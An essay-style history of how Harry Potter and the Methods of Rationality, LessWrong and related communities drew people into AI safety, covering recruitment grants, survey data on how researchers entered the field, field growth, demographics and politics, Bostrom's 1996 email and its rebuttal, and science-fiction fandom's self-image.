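Yudkowsky worked real psychology into the plot. When Harry meets Hermione, he tells her that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a secret rule, and that she can test other sets of three to find it. She guesses that each number must be two more than the last, and every set she tries fits her guess. The rule is only that the numbers increase. She could have found her mistake by trying a set she expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 10. The psychologist Peter Wason ran this experiment in 1960, and most of his subjects made the same error.

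Yudkowsky did not want the story to be about AI. In 2010 he removed a mention of Friendly AI from a LessWrong discussion of the story, and wrote that "if we can't shut up about FAI while talking about Harry Potter", there might be a problem. But he didn't keep the subject out entirely. According to its inscription, which is written backwards, a magic mirror shows "your coherent extrapolated volition". This is Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and in 2004 he had proposed it as the goal of a safe superintelligence. Near the end, Voldemort is frightened by a prophecy and makes Harry swear a magically binding vow not to destroy the world. Readers can follow both scenes without knowing any of the background.

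### A real fandom

Like earlier fans, readers drew pictures, recorded songs, translated chapters and wrote their own fan fiction based on the story. Yudkowsky rewarded artists by naming minor characters after them. The story also inspired fan fiction set in other worlds, such as *Friendship Is Optimal*, about an AI built to play a character in a *My Little Pony* game.

He also set puzzles for his readers. In 2012 he paused the story at a point where Harry had to save Hermione from prison, and readers guessed nearly every part of the solution. In HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 81*, on the story's website, he apologised to students who had obsessed over the problem during their exams, and told readers, "Your job is to outwit the universe, not the author." In 2015 he gave them about two and a half days to work out how Harry could survive, which they did. If they had failed, the story would have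 had a shorter, sadder ending. Readers in many cities held parties for the final chapter, and LessWrong's *HPMOR (discussion & meta)* lists a question session that Yudkowsky gave at the one in Berkeley.

In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 admired some clever changes to Rowling's world but gave the story one and a half stars out of five.

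### Jobs and workshops in the author's notes

Yudkowsky used his notes to readers to recruit people, as well as to share writing advice and fan art. In March 2012 he announced that he was helping Anna Salamon, a colleague at the Singularity Institute, and Julia Galef, a writer known among sceptics, to launch what became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). It would teach reasoning through practical exercises. He asked for teachers, a programmer, assistants and people to try the exercises on Saturdays, preferably people who had not read the Sequences. He also advertised jobs at Quixey, a startup founded by LessWrong readers. At least one early Quixey employee later became a programmer at the institute.

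The institute supported the writing because it valued the audience. It paid Yudkowsky to work on the story full-time for a week in 2012. That December he relayed an offer to readers that he would write full-time until he finished if they gave CFAR a total of $1 million. They presumably gave less, since the story took more than two more years to finish. The entry *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Fanlore, a fan-written encyclopedia, notes that he also promoted nutritionally complete muffins.

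In June 2012, Muehlhauser wrote in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* that the institute needed people who could invent new mathematics. He preferred young people because they would be more open to radical ideas, less settled in their careers and, he believed, better at mathematics. He called the story one of the best tools for reaching them because, he said without giving figures, a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it. By 2013 supporters were leaving free paperbacks of the first 17 chapters at places such as the MIT campus, Facebook's offices and Stuyvesant, a selective New York high school.

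Several commenters doubted the emphasis on youth. One asked whether the institute would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, and Muehlhauser said of course not. Another cited a review in which mathematicians' output peaked around 30 but the average quality of their papers did not fall with age.

### Where the readers went next

The institute had begun inviting readers to stay before the story existed. In the summer of 2009, within months of LessWrong's launch, 15 of its users moved into a house in Santa Clara to work on existential risk projects, Salamon wrote that December. A Swedish software developer who spent five weeks of holiday there described the others, in the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, as the smartest and most dedicated people he had ever met. The visits became a permanent programme, which cost about $15,000 a month by 2011.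 When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked what the institute did, the institute's staff listed "evangelism" as groundwork for a future research team.

CFAR then ran a free summer programme called SPARC for mathematically gifted high school students. The first, in August 2012, lasted a week, had a budget of roughly $30,000 and included no classes on existential risk. When a commenter asked why students needed it when they already had excellent mathematics camps, someone on the institute's side replied, in part, that those camps "don't put these young students into contact with us".

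From 2015 CFAR and the institute, by then called MIRI, also ran a summer programme for adults. By the fifth year, according to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, it lasted about two weeks and combined CFAR's training, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research with MIRI's staff. Daniel Demski attended in 2017 and 2018 and later received a $30,000 grant for independent research on the theory of agents. One organiser said they could not have planned the first programme a year earlier, because AI risk had only just become a respectable worry. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, so LessWrong and CFAR were not solely responsible for bringing people to the programme.

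Alex Turner is a well-documented example of a reader who became a researcher. As a doctoral student he reviewed mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked other users what to study, and posted a method for limiting an AI's side effects. He was soon collaborating with DeepMind's safety team. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 in 2019, though Habryka doubted that this line of research would solve the main problems and mostly wanted others to copy the way Turner had learned. Turner later gave a talk called "You Should Read HPMOR", but the fund describes him entering the field through LessWrong, not through the story.

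The same report says that a substantial number of the community's top people joined after reading the story and feeling a deep connection to it, including some of that round's grant recipients and some of the people awarding the grants. It doesn't name them, but this is still better evidence of recruitment than exists for most earlier groups. People who joined the Extropians usually already wanted to talk about the future, whereas many of these readers presumably came for Harry Potter. A few success stories can't show how common this was, though surveys give some idea. Nearly all of the story's hundreds of thousands of readers went on to do other things.

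### Books for olympiad winners

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give printed copies to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. That came to about $43 for each of some 650 people.

Habryka argued that the story teaches scientific thinking unusually well because readers follow characters as they form a guess, test it and give it up. He thought olympiad contestants were exceptionally able and young enough to change their plans. Because many were minors, he was glad that the olympiads' organisers would hand out the books. He did not know Yagudin's team and called this the weakest part of the case.

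A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the proposal felt right to the fund's managers but lacked evidence. The critic said that the story was free online and had little to do with effective altruism, that books that directly explained the movement cost much less, and that olympiad winners could presumably reason already. Habryka answered that solving competition problems and thinking clearly about important questions are different skills. He also thought it would be wrong to press teenagers to join a movement. He added that the organisers had read and liked the story and would not have given out the other books.

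The defence that this wasn't recruitment is only partly convincing. Yagudin offered in his application to include a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality, and he hoped this and summer programmes like SPARC would make up for how little the story says about effective altruism. The critic was also right about the evidence, since some of the people judging the story owed their careers to it. But the grant didn't need to achieve much, because it cost slightly less than the fund gave Turner for part of a year's research. A single reader who went on to do one extra year of equally good work would have roughly justified it.

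The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had the final say, had not yet decided when a private donor paid instead. The pandemic then moved the 2020 olympiad online, which ruined the plan to hand out books there. Nobody seems to have published an account of what happened to the recipients.

The row later led the blogger Scott Alexander, who awards small grants, to turn down a proposal to distribute the story to students in Bangalore. He agreed that a surprising number of people had joined the movement through it. But people had been angry the last time someone spent charity money on fan fiction, and he hates it when people are angry at him.

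Samin, an activist, started a much larger effort in Russia in 2018, independently of the grant. He raised what was then a record sum for Russian crowdfunding and printed 21,000 three-volume copies. Most of the copies distributed went to people who had paid for them. From December 2022 he also sent copies to olympiad winners who asked for one. He had contact details for about 1,500 recipients, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. For a long time the only follow-up was an email telling some of them about a fellowship, which a couple of them won. Later his team offered about 1,700 olympiad winners a Russian edition of Yudkowsky's new book on AI, written with Nate Soares. Within days 216 of them, about one in eight, had taken a printed or electronic copy.

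Taking a free copy of the book does not mean that someone went on to change careers. Samin's impression, which he calls anecdotal, is that approximately everyone from Russia who works on AI safety got into it because of the story. In the same discussion, one former medallist said the story was part of the reason he had entered the field, and another saw no value in giving it to future researchers. In May 2026 Samin published data on what Russian olympiad winners think of the story. He has said that its long-term effect is hard to measure.

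### "Fan fiction" as a criticism

On her podcast, the linguist Emily Bender described two documents about AI as bad fan fiction. One was a Google DeepMind paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The other was *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario co-written by Alexander in which AI speeds up its own development until people lose control of it.

Bender explains the comparison in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025). Fan fiction borrows a world that its readers already know, so the writer has much less to explain. In her view, both documents borrow a world that Bostrom and others invented, and they make sense only to people who take its logic for granted. She has nothing against fan fiction, and she dropped the word "bad" because she isn't a member of this fandom and can't judge. She now calls such documents disguised fan fiction because they are presented as science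 or policy advice.

This criticism doesn't apply to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which has a disclaimer about Rowling's ownership and was never presented as a forecast. For *AI 2027*, it is a useful warning that people who have shared a set of assumptions for years may stop noticing them, but it doesn't show that any particular assumption is false. A forecast can rely on old ideas and still be right, so judging *AI 2027* requires examining its estimates, which its authors published alongside the scenario.

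Konstantinou also calls AI doom fan fiction but draws almost the opposite conclusion. He rejects Yudkowsky's transhumanism and his certainty, but thinks dismissing the danger would be a mistake. He argues that if a self-taught writer of fan fiction could do so much to shape how powerful people imagine the future, other citizens should start imagining and arguing for futures of their own.

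## What surveys say about how people entered the field

Jaan Tallinn and Alex Turner have both explained what brought them to AI safety, but most people in the field have never published an account of how they got there. Surveys give a rough idea of how typical such stories are. The most detailed surveys come from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know whether its spending on recruitment and training had worked.

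### What people remembered in 2020

In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on problems that affect the long-term future, or who seemed likely to. The organisers asked advisers to suggest promising people who had come to their attention since 2017, and did not accept volunteers. Respondents described in a paragraph or two how they had come to this work, and one organiser read and sorted every answer by where the person had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas.

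The related ideas were most often rationalism and Bostrom's work on existential risk. Futurism and transhumanism, such as Kurzweil's books, came up only occasionally.

The median respondent was 20 at first contact, and 27% were 18 or younger. The median year of first contact was 2015. Someone who was 20 in 2015 was born around the time *Extropy* published its forecasts and was about 11 when the first Singularity Summit took place. The L5 Society and the Extropians list could hardly have recruited such a person directly, and could have influenced them only through what former members later wrote or founded.

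A friend, partner, relative or someone else they knew personally helped 79 of the 217 respondents (36%) make first contact. In about a quarter of cases, that person played a central role. No more than two respondents named the same person, so a few charismatic recruiters did not bring this group together.

The organiser had to make some debatable choices when sorting the answers. If a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to someone who loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, the organiser credited the story rather than the friend. This makes writing look more important, and friends less important, than they would under a stricter rule.

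The EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, included a similar question in the same year. The answers were broadly similar, but a somewhat larger share of Open Philanthropy's respondents than of the EA Survey's had come in through LessWrong and the Harry Potter story. Perhaps people who arrive that way are more likely to work on the long-term future, or perhaps Open Philanthropy's advisers knew more of them.

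About 4% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered the ideas in a class, nearly always a university philosophy class. The organiser was surprised that this was more than the share who first encountered them through Bostrom's work. Others had read a popular *Wait But Why* post about superintelligence that drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil, so Bostrom reached more people than the figure for his own work suggests.

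The organisers also asked each respondent for the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, and got 867 answers. Only 45% to 50% of the answers clearly had to do with effective altruism, rationalism or something connected with them, even though a funder of these communities had picked out the respondents. The rest included supportive families and naturally open minds.

### What had changed by 2023

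Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, gives the main results of a second survey, which the same funder ran in 2023. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety organisations and some promising people at the start of their careers. They again listed up to four top influences, this time on their careers, without choosing from a menu. These are some of the answers:

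| Influence | People who listed it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong and the organisation that runs it | 15 | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
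| MATS, a research training programme | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The entries most closely tied to the older communities are Yudkowsky, LessWrong, Bostrom, Bostrom's institute and Alexander. Together they received 82 mentions, the same number as university groups. They influenced 25% of respondents if nobody listed more than one of them, but 11% if everyone who listed one of the others also listed Yudkowsky. The true share is presumably in between, perhaps with a few more people who named influences too rare for the published list.

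By 2023 a substantial minority of respondents still traced their careers to this lineage, but most did not mention it. These answers understate its influence on their ideas, because a student group may well discuss Bostrom. When a respondent credits the group, the survey doesn't record the earlier influences on it.

The figures for student groups and career advice are probably too high. Bergal points out that the funder found some respondents through organisations that do this sort of recruiting, and that respondents who knew who was asking may have thought first of projects the funder paid for. Of all respondents, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and Bergal's article argues that more people should take up this work, so Bergal has an interest in the results. The results also mostly reflect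 the years 2020 to 2022.

### A few of the stories behind the numbers

Bergal couldn't publish the written answers to the survey, so the article gives personal accounts instead, from people the team considers successful. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, read the Harry Potter story at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He still expected to go into finance. He then attended a summer programme, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge, had a call with 80,000 Hours and did three internships before he settled on AI safety. It is hard to say how much of his career the story explains, since he nearly took a trading job even after all the early influences.

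Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, also read the story and LessWrong at school, but he did not expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. Marius Hobbhahn was given Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, and he chose his degrees to prepare for AI safety. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and says it would not exist without MATS.

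Two others worried about AI before they met any of these groups. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that somebody should make sure it went well, but he did not know that anyone was working on it. Adam Kaufman knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed it was far off. Both found colleagues at Harvard, and Kaufman thinks that without the student group there he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. The L5 Society had helped its founders in much the same way.

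These accounts are more useful for showing how people move through the field than for counting people, because Bergal chose the accounts and says they are to some extent cherry-picked.

### The decline of LessWrong as a way in

Since 2014, the EA Survey has asked people where they first heard of effective altruism, so it shows change over time better than Open Philanthropy's two surveys. In 2014, 39.1% named LessWrong, more than any other source. By 2024, its share was in single digits. LessWrong's early lead may partly reflect who filled in the first surveys, but its share kept falling for years.

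In *EA Survey 2022*, respondents had most often first heard of effective altruism through personal contacts (22.6%), 80,000 Hours (13.5%) and books, articles or blog posts (13.1%). By 2024, the share for personal contacts had fallen to 17.9% and the share for 80,000 Hours had risen to 15.8%. Almost a quarter of the newest members in the 2024 survey had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours.

LessWrong's role in getting people involved in effective altruism has declined less than its role in introducing them to it. In 2014, 44.1% of respondents said LessWrong had helped them get involved, and since 2017 the figure has been around 20%. Many people apparently hear about effective altruism elsewhere and start reading LessWrong later.

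In 2024, 111 survey respondents said a particular book had introduced them to the movement, and only five of them (4.5%) named the Harry Potter story. That is an undercount, because others mentioned the story under LessWrong. Peter Singer, a philosopher who writes about poverty and animals, received over a third of the mentions of authors, and Yudkowsky received less than 4%.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI safety, because many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and came to the movement for those reasons. Compared with effective altruism, AI safety probably has a smaller share of Singer's readers and a larger share of Yudkowsky's. This fits the 2023 survey, in which 37 people listed Yudkowsky's writing and 14 listed Singer's.

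The 2024 organisers also coded 1,196 descriptions of first contact by whether the movement had sought the person out. It had done so in 31% of cases, for example through an advertisement or a student group. In another 24%, the person had come across something the movement had published, such as a career guide they found by searching. The remaining 45% involved neither, and included cases where the person heard about the movement from a friend.

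### A field of more than a thousand people

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, and by 2025 there were over a thousand. The most detailed estimate counts staff organisation by organisation:

| Full-time workers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and other work | 100 | 500 |
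| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

This rough estimate is based on web searches, organisations' own sites and some guesses about how many employees at broader institutes work on AI safety. It leaves out many groups in China and academics who do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, said the group had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave 10. But someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

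Technical research doubled in three years while the rest of the field grew fivefold, so much of the growth was in jobs for which LessWrong did not prepare people particularly well. Government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States had about 135 of the 1,100 workers. The two institutes that grew out of the mailing lists, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had about ten technical researchers when that work ended in 2024. Their offshoots are larger. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute, had about 40 staff.

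In a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, most were under 30. About 60% had been involved for less than two years, even though the organisers advertised the survey on the community's own websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Because of how it was advertised, the survey can't show how many researchers read neither site.

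### Courses, fellowships and policy jobs

Newcomers increasingly enter through formal training. BlueDot Impact, which has run courses on AI safety since 2021, has reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field, 80,000 Hours reports. One estimate put the whole field at 1,100 workers in 2025. Since it is unlikely that nearly all of them had taken a BlueDot course, the field has probably grown since then, and BlueDot probably counts some jobs that the estimate leaves out.

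Fellowships, which usually pay people to work with a mentor for a few months, are also growing fast. Two organisations that run them expected about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others in 2026, roughly twice the number of people who worked in the field a year earlier. The field would gain fewer people than that, because one person may do several fellowships and some fellows will leave afterwards. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and one policy fellowship drew thousands of applications for a single round.

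Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more people doing important work in AI safety came through effective altruism, and that people now more often discover AI safety directly. The growth of the courses and the publicity that followed ChatGPT both fit this view. But nobody seems to have published a survey of how people who joined in 2025 or 2026 first encountered the field, so Bergal's view is an informed impression.

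It is less clear how many newcomers already worked in machine learning. Around 2022 Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers and found that only 39% had heard of AI alignment, so the field had not been recruiting from most of the profession. Safety papers now appear regularly at the main machine learning conferences, but the fellowships still mostly produce junior researchers, and organisations complain that they can't find enough senior ones to supervise them. This shortage should have eased if many experienced machine learning researchers were moving into safety.

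AI safety organisations say they are open to hiring outsiders. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), on what these organisations look for when they hire, concludes that people don't need ten years' experience or a niche skill, though it recommends learning about AI safety quickly. Employers often want policy staff who understand both AI and government, but finance and legal staff can come from any professional background.

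Outsiders do not always find it easy to enter the field. In the comments on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, reported that several people had said former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The commenter replied that public health workers constantly make decisions without enough information. Personal connections may still be the best way into jobs such as running programmes, which usually call for someone who already knows the field.

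### What is missing is a comparison group

All these surveys rely on memory, and people may remember a striking book better than several dull conversations that did more to change their plans. The surveys also reach only people who stayed in the field, so they miss anyone who read the Sequences, spent a summer with the Singularity Institute and then took up another career. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, based on interviews with eleven researchers, warns about this survivorship bias and says that its sample isn't random.

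Without data on readers who did not enter the field, one cannot work out how likely a reader of LessWrong was to enter AI safety. Suppose that 11% of the field, or about 120 people out of 1,100, credits Yudkowsky's writing. That percentage is consistent with 100,000 serious readers, of whom roughly one in 800 entered the field, or with only 10,000, of whom roughly one in 80 did.

The surveys are equally weak evidence of what people would have done otherwise. To illustrate the value of recruitment, 80,000 Hours calculates that BlueDot could have added the equivalent of about 100 whole careers, but it does so by assuming that BlueDot made each of its nearly 1,000 successful students 10% more likely to join the field. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but a programme that chooses a few determined people from many applicants would have a high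 success rate even if it taught them nothing.

Rejected applicants could provide the missing comparison. Many programmes turn away candidates who are nearly as good as those they accept, sometimes almost by chance. Following both groups for five years would show how much difference being accepted makes, and would be far more convincing than asking those accepted how much the programme helped them.

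In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, 13 of the 217 respondents mentioned that they had discovered two of these communities separately, often rationalism and effective altruism, and only later learned that the two were connected. These respondents had more than one way into the field. The true number of such people is probably higher, because respondents weren't asked about this.

### Astronomers and science fiction

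None of the surveys counted how many people in AI safety like science fiction. Many probably do, but a high figure would mean little without a similar figure for other scientists. For comparison, Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, asked people at Britain's national astronomy conference whether they loved or loathed science fiction, and whether it had influenced their career or life choices. They answered both questions with one sticker on a chart at the bottom of a poster.

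Of the 239 people who answered, 93% said they liked science fiction and 69% said it had influenced them. Six people said they disliked it but had been strongly influenced by it.

The chart was anonymous and unsupervised, and only 37% of in-person attendees took part. Stanway thinks most of the others never noticed it among some 180 posters, but people who enjoy science fiction were surely more likely to stop at a poster about exploding stars in novels and films. Even if science fiction had influenced none of the people who did not respond, the 164 who said it had influenced them would still be a quarter of in-person attendees.

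The direction of influence is uncertain too. In a smaller survey of Stanway's university group, several astronomers said they had been interested in science before science fiction. Another researcher surveyed 575 people interested in both science and *Doctor Who*, and at least three-quarters said the series had not affected their education or career. However, people are less likely to report an influence from a single programme than from science fiction in general, and only about a third of the respondents worked in science.

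Even if a survey found that 90% of AI safety researchers liked science fiction, that would be poor evidence about the origins of the field. A similar share of British astronomers like the genre, and astronomy is thousands of years older than science fiction fandom.

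## Gender, race and politics in these groups and in AI safety

The L5 Society was 86% male in 1983, and LessWrong's readers were 89% male forty years later. This similarity suggests, but does not prove, that AI safety got its mostly white and male make-up from the hobby groups that came before it.

Michaud's *The New Demographics of Space* (1986) collects space groups' surveys of their own members. Hughes's *Politics of the WTA* (2006) gives the political views of the World Transhumanist Association's members. Reynolds's *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (2008), a critical blog post, reports how many of those members were men.

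The rationalists survey themselves often. In *Rat Traps*, Han calls the reader survey of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, the closest thing to a census of the community. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares those readers with the American public, though its author warns that an AI wrote much of the analysis. The best figures on newcomers to AI safety are in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which covers applicants to its research fellowship.

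| Date | Who answered | Men | Race | Politics | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Readers of a science fiction magazine | 93.3% | Not known | Not known | The magazine's own survey |
| 1981 | Readers of Analog | 75.1% | Not known | Not known | Michaud |
| 1983 | L5 Society members | 86% | Not known | 31% Republican, 25% Democrat, 8% Libertarian | Michaud |
| 1985 | Members of the Planetary Society, another space group | 85% | Not known | Not known | Michaud |
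| 2005 | World Transhumanist Association members | Not known | Not known | 38% left of centre, 22% libertarian, 2% conservative | Hughes |
| 2008 | World Transhumanist Association members | 90% | Not known | Not known | Reynolds |
| 2023 | 558 LessWrong readers | 89% (sex at birth) | 79% white | 32% liberal, 25% libertarian, 22% social democratic | The community's own survey |
| 2024 | Astral Codex Ten readers | Not known | Not known | 35% liberal, 30% social democratic, 20% libertarian | Han |
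| 2024 | 2,078 effective altruists | 69% | 75% white | 70% left of centre, 7% libertarian | EA Survey |
| 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Almost 90% | Not known | 55% progressive | Online survey of the field |
| 2025 | Astral Codex Ten readers | 88% | 87% white | 65% Democrat, 10% Republican | *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* |
| 2026 | 1,373 MATS applicants | 67% | Too few answers | Not known | MATS |

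Most of these respondents were self-selected, and the surveys worded their questions differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The LessWrong figure would be lower if it counted gender rather than sex, because about 6% of respondents were trans women.

The Extropians are missing from the table because nobody seems to have counted them. In a 2001 exchange on their mailing list, Amara Graps, who had been to three of their conferences, recalled that about a third of attendees were women and that most of them had not come as someone's partner. Another member, who had been to only one, thought many of the women had come because of a partner's interest. He suggested an anonymous questionnaire at the next conference.

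### Whether AI safety inherited its make-up

The space groups were much more male than the public that cared about space. A study for NASA found that men outnumbered women by about two to one among Americans who were interested in space exploration and well informed about it, but in the L5 Society the ratio was six to one. Women who cared about space were either less likely than men to hear of the society or less likely to join once they had.

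Science fiction's readership has become much less male. Magazine surveys found that 92% of readers were men in 1963, 67% in 2003 and 59% in 2011. In an online survey of 909 science fiction and fantasy readers in 2015 and 2016, 54.5% were women. The magazines had different audiences and the online survey relied on volunteers, but the direction is clear. If AI safety inherited its gender balance from science fiction, it did so from an earlier generation of readers.

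Computing is a simpler explanation, because a new field that hired programmers and machine learning researchers would be mostly male even if its founders had never read science fiction. About 80% of software engineers are men. In 2018 *Wired* and the company Element AI estimated that women were 12% of the researchers contributing to three leading machine learning conferences.

The two explanations overlap, because these groups also drew on programmers. Computing was the most common profession in the L5 Society in 1983, at 18% of members. By 2023, about 56% of LessWrong survey respondents worked in computing or studied it. But the share of men was about the same in both groups, so the number of programmers can't fully explain it.

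The 2024 survey of alignment researchers also found a higher proportion of men than in software engineering, with almost nine men for every woman instead of four. This may be a legacy of the older communities, or it may result from advertising the survey on the community's own websites. The 2026 MATS applicants included about two men for every woman, a lower ratio than in software engineering. But MATS also takes people for policy work, where there are more women, so this comparison is imperfect too.

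Race would be a better test than gender, because computing and the older groups differ more in their racial makeup. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China. On LessWrong, 5% of respondents in 2023 were East Asian and 4% had roots in the Indian subcontinent. The inheritance theory would be much weaker if AI safety researchers resembled the rest of machine learning in this respect, and much stronger if they resembled LessWrong. MATS has too few answers about race to show which they resemble, and the other surveys of the field don't settle it.

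Black people are scarce in all the groups for which there are figures. Only four of the 550 or so LessWrong respondents who answered the question about race were Black, and the share among Astral Codex Ten's readers was 0.6%, compared with 17.6% in the survey of the American public. The early space movement had a similar gap. According to a government report that Michaud cites, support for the space programme grew substantially among white Americans in the late 1970s but hardly at all among Black Americans.

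### Politics

The reputation for libertarianism is partly deserved. In LessWrong's first survey, in 2009, 45% of respondents called themselves libertarians. The share had fallen to 25% by 2014 and was the same in 2023. That is still far higher than in the general public, but liberals and social democrats together outnumber libertarians by about two to one on LessWrong and three to one among Astral Codex Ten's readers. Libertarians are a small minority among effective altruists.

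There are far fewer conservatives, who made up 2% of LessWrong's survey respondents in 2023 and four of the roughly 125 alignment researchers. This may matter more now that many people in the field want laws passed, since they have few colleagues who can tell them how an argument sounds to a conservative legislator.

The older groups were more divided. The Space Review reports that, according to a speaker named Gainor, some space activism in the 1970s was liberal, and Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan later split the pro-space groups. The writers closest to the L5 Society, such as Heinlein and Pournelle, were often conservative, and in 1982 other science fiction writers founded a group called Red Shift to oppose their views.

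The transhumanists argued about the same thing. Hughes, a democratic socialist, complained in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that much transhumanist politics came from "elitist, male, American libertarianism". He thought this libertarianism left transhumanists unable to answer worries about fairness and safety. A few years later he posted the World Transhumanist Association's survey results to defend it against the charge that it was socialist. A 2012 survey reported by IEET, the think tank Hughes directed, found that transhumanists were alike in almost everything except politics. Most were white, male, urban, educated and not religious.

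### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Nick Bostrom, then 23, joined a discussion on the Extropians list about how bluntly to speak to outsiders. He wrote that he liked statements that were repugnant but logically correct. His example was a sentence asserting that Black people are more stupid than white people, which he said he liked and thought was true. He explained that he meant average IQ scores, that he did not dislike Black people, and that he might be wrong about the facts. He said most people would hear the sentence as hateful, and he wrote out a racial slur to illustrate this. He concluded that many members of the list would appreciate such bluntness, but that it would work badly with other people.

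On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology, after hearing that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views then or now. He also said he had apologised to the list within a day of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care is unfair and can cause differences in ability. He said he had no expertise on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups and would leave that question to others.

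That last part drew most of the criticism. Many readers thought he had apologised for the slur and the tone but had not taken back the claim. His defenders replied that he was being honest by declining to judge a question outside his field. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words as reckless and reprehensible. Oxford opened an investigation and said it condemned the views in the email in the strongest terms. That August, according to Bostrom, the university told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

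The critics had the better argument on the substance. Average scores on IQ tests differ between racial groups in the United States, but nobody has shown that genes cause the difference, and Bostrom could have said so without being a geneticist. People often mistake the fact that genes explain part of the variation *within* a group for evidence about the gap between groups. Seeds from one packet grow to different heights in the same pot partly because of their genes, but if half the packet goes into a second pot with poor soil, the difference in average height between the pots is due to the soil. The economist William Dickens and the psychologist James Flynn estimated that Black Americans narrowed the gap with white Americans by four to seven points between 1972 and 2002, which is much too fast for genetic change.

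Bostrom's email is one message in an archive of 130,000, so it can't show that the Extropians were generally racist. It is better evidence of how they talked to each other, since Bostrom expected the list's readers to enjoy an offensive claim for its bluntness. A group that rewards such claims will probably drive away many of the people the claims are about.

### Fans who thought they were a superior type

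A. E. van Vogt's 1940 novel *Slan* is about a persecuted race of mutants who are smarter than ordinary people and make plans that take a century to carry out. Readers began to say "fans are slans", mostly as a joke, and some moved into shared houses they called Slan Shacks. One fan, Claude Degler, spent much of the 1940s calling for a compound in the Ozarks where fans would breed a new species. At the 1941 World Science Fiction Convention, Heinlein told his audience that fans, unlike most other people, thought in terms of thousands of years.

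In *Speculative Whiteness*, Carroll (2024) argues that this started a lasting tradition. In Carroll's account, disaffected fans came to see foresight as an inborn gift of a few, whom the short-sighted masses exploit and resent. This idea could easily merge with the very similar white supremacist claim that white people evolved to plan ahead and Black people did not, and some novels helped combine the two. One of Carroll's examples is *Lucifer's Hammer*, by Pournelle and Larry Niven, in which a cannibal army under a Black leader attacks survivors trying to rebuild civilisation. Carroll sees traces of the tradition in Silicon Valley and in longtermism, particularly among those who want the most intelligent people to have more children.

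This is partly true. Yudkowsky's shock levels also rank people by how radical a future they can contemplate calmly, with his own circle at the top. LessWrong's surveys ask respondents for their IQ, and in 2023 the quarter who answered that question reported an average of 135. The habit of recruiting among mathematics olympiad winners fits the pattern too.

But Carroll's own evidence shows that most fans rejected the racist version. They ridiculed Degler, and many were revolted by how much his breeding plan resembled Nazism. In 2015, when right-wing campaigns called the Sad Puppies and Rabid Puppies filled the Hugo Awards ballot with their own choices, voters in most categories preferred the option "No Award" to the Sad Puppies' picks. N. K. Jemisin, a Black novelist whom the leader of the Rabid Puppies had attacked in racist terms, later won three Hugos in a row.

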